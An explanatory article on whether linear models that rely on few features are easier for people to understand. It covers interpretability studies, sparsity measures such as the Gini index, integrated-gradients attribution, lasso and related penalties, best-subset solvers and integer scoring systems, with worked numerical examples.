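# Whether Linear Models That Rely on Few Features Are Easier for People to Understand

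## Linear models and what it means to understand one

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each of its inputs by a number and adding up the results. The inputs are called features, and might include the floor area of an apartment, a patient's age, or the presence of a word in an email. The number for each feature is called its weight, or coefficient. Linear models remain common where someone may have to explain a decision. For example, Lipton reported in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the credit-scoring company FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using linear credit models.

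Many researchers hold that people understand a linear model better when most of its weight sits on a few features. Some training methods are designed to produce such models. The lasso, for example, pushes some weights to exactly zero. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to raise its error, can have a similar effect. Whether people understand these models better has to be tested, and the answer depends on what they are trying to do with the model.

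### A prediction worked by hand

A linear model with n features computes b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is the value of a feature and each w is that feature's weight. The intercept, b, is a constant that doesn't depend on the features. If the outcome is a quantity, such as a price, the sum is the prediction and the model is a linear regression.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, fitted a linear model with two features to apartment sales on New York's Upper West Side. Each bathroom adds $350,000 to the predicted price, each square foot adds $1,000, and the intercept is −$260,000. For one apartment with two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet, the model predicts $700,000 + $1,240,000 − $260,000 = $1,680,000. The apartment sold for $1,700,000.

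For yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression computes the same kind of sum, s, and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, wrote out the procedure for people who know only arithmetic. The steps are to multiply each input by its weight, add the products and the intercept, convert the total to a probability, and answer yes if that probability is at least 0.5. Because the conversion is nonlinear, one more unit of a feature doesn't always change the probability by the same amount.

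Training searches for the weights that minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits cases whose outcome is already known. Linear regression usually minimises the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual outcomes, a method called least squares. Squaring makes large misses count disproportionately. The same apartment model undervalued another apartment by $560,000, and that miss counts 784 times as much as the $20,000 one above. The usual loss for logistic regression grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer.

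A common measure of yes-or-no models is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The model orders three of the four sick-healthy pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. If we add eight obviously healthy patients who all score close to zero, the AUC rises to 0.95, although the model is no better at the hard cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a real instance from fertility medicine, where a sample full of obvious cases had inflated a reported AUC, and gives it as one more reason to want a model that people can inspect.

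### Why fewer features should help

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, gave two reasons to be dissatisfied with least squares. The first is accuracy, because the weights can vary widely from one sample to the next, and shrinking them can reduce the error. The second is interpretation, because an analyst with many predictors would often like to find "a smaller subset that exhibits the strongest effects". Tibshirani wrote that an older method, ridge regression, leaves a model that is not easy to interpret because it shrinks weights without setting any to zero. In an example with prostate cancer patients, the lasso kept three of eight clinical measures. Tibshirani used simulations to examine accuracy but took the gain in interpretation as evident. He had in mind a data analyst asking which effects matter, rather than a judge or a nurse deciding a single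 case.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is concerned with that second kind of reader. Rudin mainly argues that people who make serious decisions should have a model they can read instead of an opaque model with a separate explanation. For data in tables with meaningful columns, she considers sparsity (most weights exactly zero) a useful measure of interpretability, since people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two, and a short model lets them see how the features act together. This limit is relevant to how large a model a person can take in, but it doesn't establish whether people judge better with a model that falls below it.

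Rudin also makes a practical argument for short models. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 entries. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, the share is about 73%, compared with roughly 5% for a form with five entries. This is a strong argument, but it concerns data entry errors rather than comprehension. Another of her examples does concern comprehension. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who could read the model would notice this and allow for it.

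Rudin, both alone and with later co-authors, treats sparsity as only one part of interpretability. Rudin and colleagues describe training as minimising the loss plus a constant times an "interpretability penalty". The penalty could be the number of features, for example, or a rule that the prediction must rise whenever a certain feature rises. They doubt that anyone would find an image classifier interpretable if it used only a few pixels, even though it would be very sparse. They also claim less for readable models than enthusiasts do, because a person who can read a model may well decide to distrust it.

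Other papers state the assumption with fewer qualifications. According to *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025), a model's reasoning is easier for a person to follow when the model uses only a small subset of the features, and the lasso is the standard example of this approach. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of many methods, uses the sparsity of linear models as a proxy for their interpretability.

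### Lipton's objection

Lipton argued against the belief that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. (A neural network passes its inputs through successive layers of weighted sums.) He distinguished three senses in which a model might be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably reaches a single solution. Lipton readily gave linear models the advantage in this third sense.

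Simulatability depends on a model's size. A linear model over 10,000 gene measurements takes 10,000 multiplications, while a network with five inputs and one layer of three units takes 18. People's patience and memory vary, but not by enough to make the linear model easier to simulate, so Lipton concludes that a large enough linear model can be less transparent than a compact network. This conclusion is consistent with favoring short models. It relies on the same intuition as Tibshirani's, and Lipton says that his strict sense of transparency fits the common preference for sparse linear models over dense ones.

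Decomposability is more problematic. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. If frail people get vaccinated more often, a model without those features can make the vaccine look harmful. Cutting features therefore simplifies the arithmetic but can make a remaining weight easier to misread. Lipton argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense. Rudin is closer to him on this than the titles of their papers suggest, since she thinks the definition must change from one domain to the next.

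### What a person might do with a model

The different senses of transparency describe properties of models, but an experiment on understanding has to give people a task. At least five different tasks are called "understanding."

Simulation is the most direct task, in which a person is given an apartment and must say what the model will predict for it. Predicting the effect of a changed input can take less work. If the model prices an apartment at $1,680,000, a person can find its price with a third bathroom by adding the bathroom weight of $350,000 to get $2,030,000, without using the floor area or the intercept. Slack and colleagues call this the "what if" task. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) also describes the reverse, in which a person must say what would have to change for the model to give a desired output.

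Two more tasks concern the person's own decision: following the model's advice and detecting its errors. The New York model is more accurate than most people on ordinary apartments, so a buyer does well to follow its advice on those. Error detection matters on unusual apartments. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the model predicts $1,516,000, which is too high because it adds the full amount for every bathroom however few bedrooms there are. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues scored both tasks by the distance between a person's estimate and the model's prediction. A small distance is good on ordinary apartments but bad on the unusual one, so someone who always copied the model would score very well at following advice and never catch an error.

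The last task is to find a flaw in the model before any particular case reveals it. The researchers did this when they saw the large weight on bathrooms, worked out where it would lead to bad predictions, and chose their odd apartments accordingly.

People who are good at one of these abilities will not necessarily be good at the others. Simulation requires only knowledge of the model, and a person can perfectly reproduce a prediction that is wrong. Catching the error also requires some knowledge of apartments and enough spare attention to notice that three bathrooms is strange. In the first two experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at simulation. Yet people who saw a model's weights corrected the three-bathroom price less than people who saw only its predictions. With small neural networks, Slack and colleagues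 found that participants did better than chance at simulation but not at the "what if" task.

A further reason is that people have to study the explanation in a simulation task but can skip it when making a real decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two situations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants saw photographs of meals with explanations from a simulated AI system, which judged whether the fat content exceeded a certain percentage and was correct three times out of four. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the system had recognised. When 183 people had to predict the system's answer, they were right 64% of the time with either type. In a separate experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the system's help. When the system was wrong,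 they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals but only 48% with the ingredient lists, which most of them preferred.

Neither the prediction task nor people's preferences had revealed that gap. Only 65 participants saw explanations while making decisions, though the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The system was not a linear model, so the percentages provide little evidence about weights and features. They do show that equal scores at simulation can accompany unequal scores at catching errors.

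### Tests with people and tests without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of testing interpretability into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, for example doctors making diagnoses with the model's help. This gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow and expensive. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but it simplifies the task so that lay participants can stand in for specialists. Simulation experiments usually belong here. Buçinca and colleagues call simulation a "proxy task", but it still involves people. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher instead measures some formal property of the model as a proxy for interpretability.

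Feature count is a proxy of this last kind, and so is any measure of how concentrated a model's weight is on a few features. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a researcher may report a sparser model as an improvement if someone has already shown, with people, that sparsity is the right thing to measure. They also give reasons why a count alone might fail. It cannot compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples. A specialist may also group several features into one familiar idea, and may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller, more opaque one. Slack and colleagues proposed a different proxy, the number of arithmetic and logical operations needed to run the model on an input, and tested it on people.

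Few researchers test with people whether their explanations are understandable. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported one. The search will have missed user studies that the abstract didn't mention, but Suh and colleagues note that even ten times as many would be only 7%. They also read the papers that mentioned people but ran no test with them. In some, the researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. In others, they took it as obvious that a concise explanation is clear.

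## How the concentration of weight is measured

The simplest way to measure how many features a linear model relies on is to count its nonzero weights. But a model can put nearly all its weight on two features and still give every other feature a tiny weight. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) examined fifteen measures used in signal processing and related fields. They considered the count unsuited to most practical uses because a tiny value adds as much to it as a large one.

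Two linear models with eight features each, all on the same scale, can differ in feature concentration. For example, an even model might have weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, while a top-heavy model has one weight of 2, one of 1, and six of 0.01. Both have eight non-zero weights, so neither is sparse, but six of the top-heavy model's features hardly matter. There are several ways to measure feature concentration.

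### Ratios, shares and the Gini index

One measure divides the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights) by the largest absolute weight. The result is 1 if one feature has all the weight and n if n features have equal weights. It is 4.4/0.9 = 4.89 for the even model and 3.06/2 = 1.53 for the top-heavy model. Another measure is the share of weights that are at least 1% as large as the largest. In the even model, the cutoff is 0.009 and every weight passes, so the share is 100%. In the top-heavy model, the cutoff is 0.02 and only two of the eight weights pass, so the share is 25%.

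Both measures are easy to compute but can mislead. The ratio is 2 for a model with two equal weights, but it is also 2 for a model with one weight of 1 and ten of 0.1, which gives a reader eleven numbers to consider. The share depends on the cutoff. If the six small weights in the top-heavy model rise from 0.01 to 0.02, the share rises from 25% to 100%, while the ratio rises only from 1.53 to 1.56. Hurley and Rickard criticized cutoffs in general for the same reason.

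They preferred the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. To compute it, we sort the N absolute weights from smallest to largest, call them c₁ to c_N, and write C for their sum:

G = 1 − 2 × Σₖ (cₖ/C) × (N − k + ½)/N

If all the weights are equal, G is 0. If one feature has all the weight, G is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.875 for eight features and approaches 1 as N grows.

| Measure | Even model | Top-heavy model |
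|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 8 | 8 |
| ℓ1 norm divided by largest weight | 4.89 | 1.53 |
| Share of weights at least 1% of the largest | 100% | 25% |
| Gini index | 0.24 | 0.77 |

Hurley and Rickard judged the fifteen measures by six criteria, four of which come from the economist Dalton's work on inequality. Moving part of a larger weight to a smaller one should lower the score, and so should adding the same amount to every weight. Multiplying all the weights by a constant or duplicating the whole set should not change it. Making one weight very large or adding a feature with zero weight should raise it. Only the Gini index met all six criteria. The ratio fails the first one, because moving 0.1 from the weight of 0.8 in the even model to the weight of 0.2 leaves the ratio at 4.89. The same change lowers the Gini index from 0.24 to 0.20.

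The Gini index is no longer the only measure known to meet all six criteria. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (2023) proves that the PQ index, which compares two norms of the weights, meets them too. One version of the PQ index is 1 − ℓ1 / (√N · ℓ2), where ℓ1 and ℓ2 are the norms of the weights and N is the number of weights. It gives 0.08 for the even model and 0.52 for the top-heavy one, which is the same order as the Gini index but on a different scale.

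The last criterion, that an extra zero should raise the score, makes sense for signals but is awkward for measuring how readable a model is. Adding 92 unused features to the even model raises its Gini index from 0.24 to 0.94, well above the top-heavy model's 0.77, although a reader still sees the same eight weights. Comparing Gini indexes is therefore informative only when the models have the same candidate features.

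### Why raw weights mislead

All of these measures assume that the weights are comparable, but often they aren't. In the New York apartment model, the weights are $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The ratio is 1.003 and only the bathroom weight passes the 1% cutoff, so the model appears to depend on bathrooms alone. If we record floor area in thousands of square feet instead, its weight becomes $1,000,000. Floor area then has the larger weight, the ratio rises to 1.35, and both weights pass the cutoff, even though the model's predictions don't change.

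*Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) gives a similar example, a formula that predicts a car's horsepower. Its weights are 2.466 per mile per hour of top speed, −13.13 per meter of length, and 0.063 per cubic centimeter of engine displacement. Length has the largest weight in absolute value and displacement the smallest. But an extra 2,000 cubic centimeters adds 126 horsepower to the prediction, and few cars differ in length by enough to change it that much.

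The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, which measures how much the feature varies from case to case. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the software library scikit-learn, uses a model that predicts the logarithm of hourly wages for 534 people from a 1985 American survey. The largest raw weight, −0.117, is on not belonging to a union, while the weights are 0.055 for a year of education, 0.035 for a year of experience and −0.031 for a year of age. Union membership can only change by one unit, whereas ages in the survey run from 18 to 64. After multiplication by the standard deviations in the full survey, the absolute values are about 0.43 for experience, 0.36 for age, 0.14 for education and 0.04 for union membership.

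Rare features cause a similar problem. Suppose a spam filter gives a weight of 3 to a word that appears in one email out of 1,000, and a weight of 0.5 to a word that appears in half of them. The rare word has six times the weight, but multiplying each weight by the feature's standard deviation gives 0.09 for the rare word and 0.25 for the common one. Yet the rare word may well determine how the one email that contains it is classified. Rescaled weights describe the model's behavior over a whole population, so explaining a single prediction requires a different measure.

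### Integrated gradients

An attribution is the part of a prediction that a method credits to one feature. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) write that people who debug linear models look at each weight multiplied by the value of its feature. They wanted an equivalent for neural networks, where the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes) takes the place of the weight.

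The gradient at the input isn't enough to measure a feature's contribution, because the output may have levelled off there. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so multiplying gradient by value gives the feature a contribution of zero. Logistic regression has the same problem, since its probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1.

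Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a reference input, called the baseline, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

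For most neural networks a computer has to approximate the integral. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, proved that no approximation is necessary when the model is a weighted sum followed by a single function A, known as an activation function. Logistic regression has this form. The proof is short:

1. Write s for the weighted sum at the input and s′ for the sum at the baseline. The intercept cancels, so s − s′ = Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ).
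2. By the chain rule, the gradient for feature i is wᵢ × A′(z), where z is the weighted sum at the current point on the line and A′ is the slope of A. Only wᵢ differs from one feature to another.
3. Along the line, z moves at a constant rate from s′ to s, so the average of A′(z) is the total change in A divided by the distance, or (A(s) − A(s′))/(s − s′).
4. Substituting this into the definition gives

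IGᵢ = (F(x) − F(x′)) × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

Each feature's fraction of the change in output thus equals its fraction of the change in the weighted sum. The formula requires s and s′ to differ. Suppose a logistic model has a weighted sum of 0 at the baseline, and two features add 1.5 and 0.5 to it. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and the features receive 75% and 25% of the increase, or about 0.29 and 0.10. If they had contributed 3 and −1 instead, the probability would be the same, but the fractions would be 150% and −50%.

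A feature with zero weight always gets zero attribution, so a sparse model has sparse attributions. Changing a feature's units also doesn't change its attribution. If we measure area in thousands of square feet instead of square feet, the weight grows by a factor of 1,000, the difference from the baseline shrinks by the same factor, and their product, which is the attribution, stays the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property as affine scale invariance.

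Calculating attributions requires choosing a baseline. For a linear regression, the attribution to feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is the feature's baseline value. For the apartment with two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet, a baseline of zero for both features gives bathrooms $700,000 and floor area $1,240,000, but the comparison is with an apartment of no size whose predicted price is −$260,000. With a baseline of two bathrooms and 1,000 square feet, bathrooms receive nothing and floor area receives $240,000. Changing the baseline reduces the explanation from two features to one, even though the model and the apartment are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list zero, the population average and samples from the training data as common baselines, and conclude that every attribution method depends on some such assumption. Anyone who reports how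 concentrated a model's attributions are should therefore report the baseline too.

### From one prediction to a whole data set

To describe a whole model, Chalasani and colleagues average the absolute value of each feature's attribution over all cases in a data set. Without the absolute values, positive and negative attributions would cancel. In a linear regression with the average case as baseline, for example, every feature's average would be exactly zero.

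Chalasani and colleagues also compute a Gini index for the attributions of each case separately and then average those indices. The result can be very different from the Gini index of the average attributions. For example, a spam filter might have equal weights on 100 words and be applied to emails that each contain exactly one of the words, all equally often. With a baseline of zero, each email has one non-zero attribution out of 100, and a Gini index of 0.99. But the average attributions are the same for all 100 words, so their Gini index is 0. Someone would have to look at all 100 words to check this filter for flaws, but at only one to decide about a single email.

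### Few features or few feature values

A linear model needs numerical inputs, so a category such as occupation has to be converted to numbers. One-hot encoding creates a column for each value and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. In the wage example, ten original features become 19 columns, six of them for occupation. A model that uses only the columns for management, professional and service jobs relies on three feature values, all from the single feature of occupation.

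Chalasani and colleagues define two quantities. Feature Value Impact is the average absolute attribution of a single column, and Feature Impact is the sum of these averages over all the columns of a categorical feature. A model can look concentrated by one measure but not by the other.

Encoding also inflates the scores of individual predictions. One of Chalasani and colleagues' data sets describes mushrooms by 22 categorical features, which become about 120 columns. Each mushroom has a 1 in only 22 of them, and with a baseline of zero the other columns get no attribution. Even if the 22 active columns had equal attributions, the Gini index would be 0.82. Partly for this reason, Chalasani and colleagues report how much a training method raises the index above that of an ordinary model, rather than the index itself.

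Feature Impact also has a weakness, because it can differ between models that make the same predictions. Suppose a wage model adds 0.1 for every occupation. Since everyone has exactly one occupation, we could move the 0.1 into the intercept without changing any prediction. With a baseline of zero, the Feature Impact of occupation is 0.1 before the move and 0 after it. Rousseeuw avoids this by adding a category's columns together into one term and measuring how much that term varies from case to case, which gives 0 either way. By this measure, the purpose of a loan, which has ten possible values, had a larger effect than its size, duration or interest rate in a model of German loan applications.

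### What the numbers leave out

Hurley and Rickard assumed that a measure of sparsity should ignore the order and signs of the values. For a linear model, this means that the score doesn't depend on which features have the large weights. The top-heavy model scores 0.77 whether its two main features are bathrooms and floor area, two pixels in a photograph, or two hashed columns, in which a formula has combined unrelated categories to save space. The score also doesn't measure whether a feature learned by a neural network corresponds to anything a person could name, which researchers have to find out by asking people. Because signs are ignored, a flu model in which vaccination seems to raise the risk gets the same score as one in which it lowers the risk by the same amount.

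## Penalties and constraints that limit the number of features

Least squares almost never gives a feature a weight of exactly zero, so a model trained on 100 features normally uses all 100. One way to get a model with fewer features is to add a penalty to the loss that increases with the size of the weights or the number that aren't zero. Another is to set a limit, such as five features, and search for the best model that meets it. Both methods make the model fit its training data less closely. How much accuracy it loses on new data depends on the method as well as the number of features.

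### The lasso and ridge regression

The lasso minimises the loss plus λ times the ℓ1 norm, where λ is a number the analyst chooses. The effect is easiest to follow when the features are uncorrelated and standardised, which means that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We can then work out each weight separately. If least squares would give a feature the weight v, and the loss is half the mean squared error, the lasso chooses the w that minimises

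½(w − v)² + λ|w|

The first term is the loss added by moving away from v, and the second is the penalty.

1. Suppose w is above zero. As w rises, the first term changes at the rate w − v and the penalty at the rate λ. At the minimum these rates add up to zero, so w = v − λ.
2. That answer is above zero only if v is greater than λ.
3. By the same reasoning, a negative weight must equal v + λ, which requires v to be less than −λ.
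4. If v lies between −λ and λ, neither answer is possible, and the minimum is at w = 0.

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. If λ is 0.5, least-squares weights of 3, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2 become lasso weights of 2.5, 0.7, 0 and 0.

Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights instead. With a penalty of ½λw², the same reasoning gives w = v/(1 + λ). Setting λ = 0.5 divides every weight by 1.5, giving about 2, 0.8, 0.27 and −0.13, so none of the weights becomes zero.

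The two penalties differ most near zero. The graph of |w| has a corner there, so the lasso penalty rises at rate λ as soon as a weight leaves zero. For the feature with v = 0.4, the first small step away from zero reduces the loss at a rate of 0.4 but raises the penalty at a rate of 0.5, so the weight stays at zero. The ridge penalty is flat at zero, so a small enough first step always reduces the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

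The lasso penalty rises at the same rate for large weights as for small ones, so the weight of 3 also loses 0.5. Removing more features therefore means shrinking the remaining weights further. To remove the feature with a weight of 1.2, we would have to raise λ to 1.2, which would cut the largest weight from 3 to 1.8. When features are correlated, the amount of shrinkage varies between them. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) gives the general formula, in which the lasso weights equal the least-squares weights for the kept features minus a correction that depends on λ, the signs of the weights and how the kept features vary together.

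In the example, both penalties reduce the ℓ1 norm from 4.8 to 3.2, but only the lasso concentrates the weights. Ridge shrinks every weight by the same factor, so the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the largest weight stays at 1.6. Under the lasso, the ratio falls to 1.28. Like the lasso, adversarial training penalizes a large ℓ1 norm.

The relaxed lasso is one remedy for the shrinkage. It uses the lasso to choose the features, refits the model on those features by least squares, and takes a weighted average of the lasso and least-squares weights. In the example, an equal mix gives weights of 2.75, 0.95, 0 and 0.

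### The elastic net and its path

The elastic net combines the two penalties:

λ × (α × ℓ1 norm + ½(1 − α) × sum of squared weights)

The elastic net is the lasso when α is 1 and ridge regression when α is 0. With uncorrelated features, it subtracts λα from the size of each weight, stopping at zero, and then divides the result by 1 + λ(1 − α). With λ and α both at 0.5, the weights in the example become 2.2, 0.76, 0.12 and 0.

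The squared term matters more when features are correlated. Suppose a data set contains the same feature twice and the two copies need a total weight of 1. The ℓ1 norm is 1 however we divide the weight between them, so the lasso penalty doesn't favor any division. The sum of squares is 1 if one copy has all the weight but 0.5 if they share it equally, so the elastic net splits the weight equally. This makes the result less arbitrary, but the model then has two features where one would do.

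Analysts rarely know the right λ in advance, so software fits a series of models, starting with a λ large enough to make every weight zero and reducing it step by step. This series is called the regularisation path. For the lasso in the example, the first feature enters when λ falls below 3, the second below 1.2, the third below 0.4 and the last below 0.2. The analyst then picks a model from the path, usually by its accuracy on data not used in the fitting.

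Computing a path takes little time. Hastie and colleagues' software fitted 100 lasso models to 500 cases with 100 features in about a hundredth of a second. Existing elastic net software could not handle the decision layers of large neural networks, so *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) introduced a solver that computes the path for such a layer in hours on a single graphics processor (GPU).

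Both penalties control the number of features only indirectly. An analyst who wants exactly ten features may find that no penalty strength produces a ten-feature model, or that the strength that does shrinks the weights too much for the model to predict well.

### Setting the number of features directly

Best subset selection finds the model with the lowest squared error among those that use at most k features. It doesn't penalise the size of the weights, so it doesn't shrink the ones it keeps. In the example, a limit of two features gives weights of 3, 1.2, 0 and 0. A related method adds a fixed penalty for each feature used, whatever its weight. Researchers call both ℓ0 methods, after the "ℓ0 norm", their name for the number of non-zero weights.

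If the features were uncorrelated, we could keep the k features with the largest weights. But when features are correlated, each weight depends on which other features are in the model, so we have to compare whole combinations. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight features out of 100. A common shortcut, forward stepwise selection, starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit, but it can miss the best combination.

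Exact solvers use branch and bound, which *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (Lucas, Meng and Mazumder, 2026) describes in detail. The solver picks a feature and divides the possible models into those that may use it and those that may not, then divides each group again by another feature. For each group, it solves an easier problem, in which a feature can be partly included, to find a loss that no model in the group can beat. Suppose the best model so far has a loss of 10, and no model without floor area can have a loss below 12. The solver can then discard every model without floor area. When no remaining group could contain a better model, the solver has proved that its best model is optimal.

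Hastie and colleagues found that the commercial solver Gurobi typically needed an hour or more for 500 cases and 100 features. Mazumder, who had helped to develop the approach, told them that Gurobi often finds the best model within three minutes and spends the rest of the time proving that no other model is better.

Before such solvers existed, statisticians had long thought the problem could not be solved for more than 30 or 40 features. Recent solvers are far faster, partly because they examine many groups of models at once on a GPU. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, selected ten features from 16,000 highly correlated ones and proved the selection optimal in 31 seconds for linear regression and 101 seconds for logistic regression. Gurobi did not finish either problem within the three-hour limit. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026), in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent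 First-order Methods*, report solving a similar linear regression problem with weaker correlations in 151 seconds.

The time needed to find the best model with a given number of features doesn't depend only on the size of the data set. On a real data set with 89,989 features and 2,300 cases, Liu and Lodi's solver took 34 seconds to find the best logistic model with five features and 37 minutes to find the best one with 45. Their slowest problem had only 500 features and 500 cases, but the solver took 72 minutes and had to examine 3.8 million groups.

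These solvers make it practical to set an exact limit on the number of features, but the best model within that limit may be only slightly better than many others. Liu and Lodi's software can also collect every combination of features whose loss is within a chosen percentage of the lowest loss.

### Scores with whole-number weights

A scoring system is a short linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, called points, so that people can apply it without a computer. Traditionally, people build one from data by fitting a penalised logistic regression and rounding the weights. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with this method using an example in which the lasso weights begin 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, and round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The penalty has already shrunk the weights, and rounding then changes them without accounting for the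 effect on the loss.

Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, avoided rounding by searching only among whole numbers, for example from −10 to 10. Their method, SLIM, minimises

share of cases misclassified + C × number of features + ε × ℓ1 norm

The constant C is the most accuracy that the method will give up to remove one feature. If C is 0.01, the method keeps a feature only if it raises training accuracy by at least one percentage point. Unlike the lasso penalty, the last term, with its tiny ε, only breaks ties between models that have the same accuracy and number of features. For example, weights of 2 and 2 give the same yes-or-no answers as weights of 1 and 1 if there is no intercept, so the method chooses the smaller pair.

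SLIM predicts only yes or no. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) presents RiskSLIM, which replaces SLIM's misclassification rate with the logistic loss so that the points also yield a probability. The weights usually run from −5 to 5, and the user can set an exact limit on the number of features or add other rules, for example that a history of seizures must not lower the predicted risk of another seizure.

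One of their scores estimates the probability that a mass on a mammogram is cancerous:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 1 |
| Patient aged 60 or over | 1 |
| Oval shape | −1 |
| Obscured margin | −1 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −2 |

A 67-year-old patient with an irregular mass and an obscured margin has a score of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which the logistic formula converts to a 73% probability of cancer. A user can read this from a printed table: 4.7% for −3, 11.9% for −2, 26.9% for −1, 50% for 0, 73.1% for 1 and 88.1% for 2. If she were 55, her score would be 0 and her risk 50%. These risks are high because all the patients in the data had a biopsy, and 46% of them had cancer.

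In this score, one point always multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, so the method has to either overstate a weaker effect or leave it out. FasterRisk solves this by dividing the total by a multiplier before converting it to a probability. One of its mammogram scores assigns 4 points for an irregular shape, 3 for an age of 60 or over, 2 for a spiculated (spiky) margin, −2 for an oval shape and −5 for a circumscribed margin. An intercept of −2 and a multiplier of about 3.3 reproduce its risk table, so a point multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. A patient over 60 with an oval mass and none of the other features scores 1, for a risk of 42%. The RiskSLIM score gives her 50%. The multiplier adds no arithmetic for the user, because the printed table already includes it.

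FasterRisk also gives up the proof of optimality for speed. It adds one feature at a time, keeping the ten best models at each step. It then swaps single features to find other models with nearly as low a loss, tries 20 multipliers for each model, and rounds one weight at a time to limit the increase in loss. The user gets a collection of scores within minutes. RiskSLIM reached a 15-minute limit on the COMPAS data whenever the model could have more than two features.

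A limit of five "features" here means five rows of the score. Another FasterRisk mammogram score has separate rows for age 45 or over and age 60 or over, so its five rows cover only four facts about the patient and the mass.

| Method | Weights in the example | Exact zeros | Shrinkage of kept weights | Computing cost | Control over feature count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 2, 0.8, 0.27, −0.13 | No | In proportion to size | Very low | None |
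| Lasso | 2.5, 0.7, 0, 0 | Yes | Same amount for each | Very low | Indirect, through λ |
| Elastic net (α = 0.5) | 2.2, 0.76, 0.12, 0 | Yes | Both kinds | Low, but hours for large decision layers | Indirect, through λ and α |
| Relaxed lasso (equal mix) | 2.75, 0.95, 0, 0 | Yes | Adjustable | Very low | Indirect, through λ |
| Best subset | 3, 1.2, 0, 0 | Yes | None | Seconds to hours | Exact limit |
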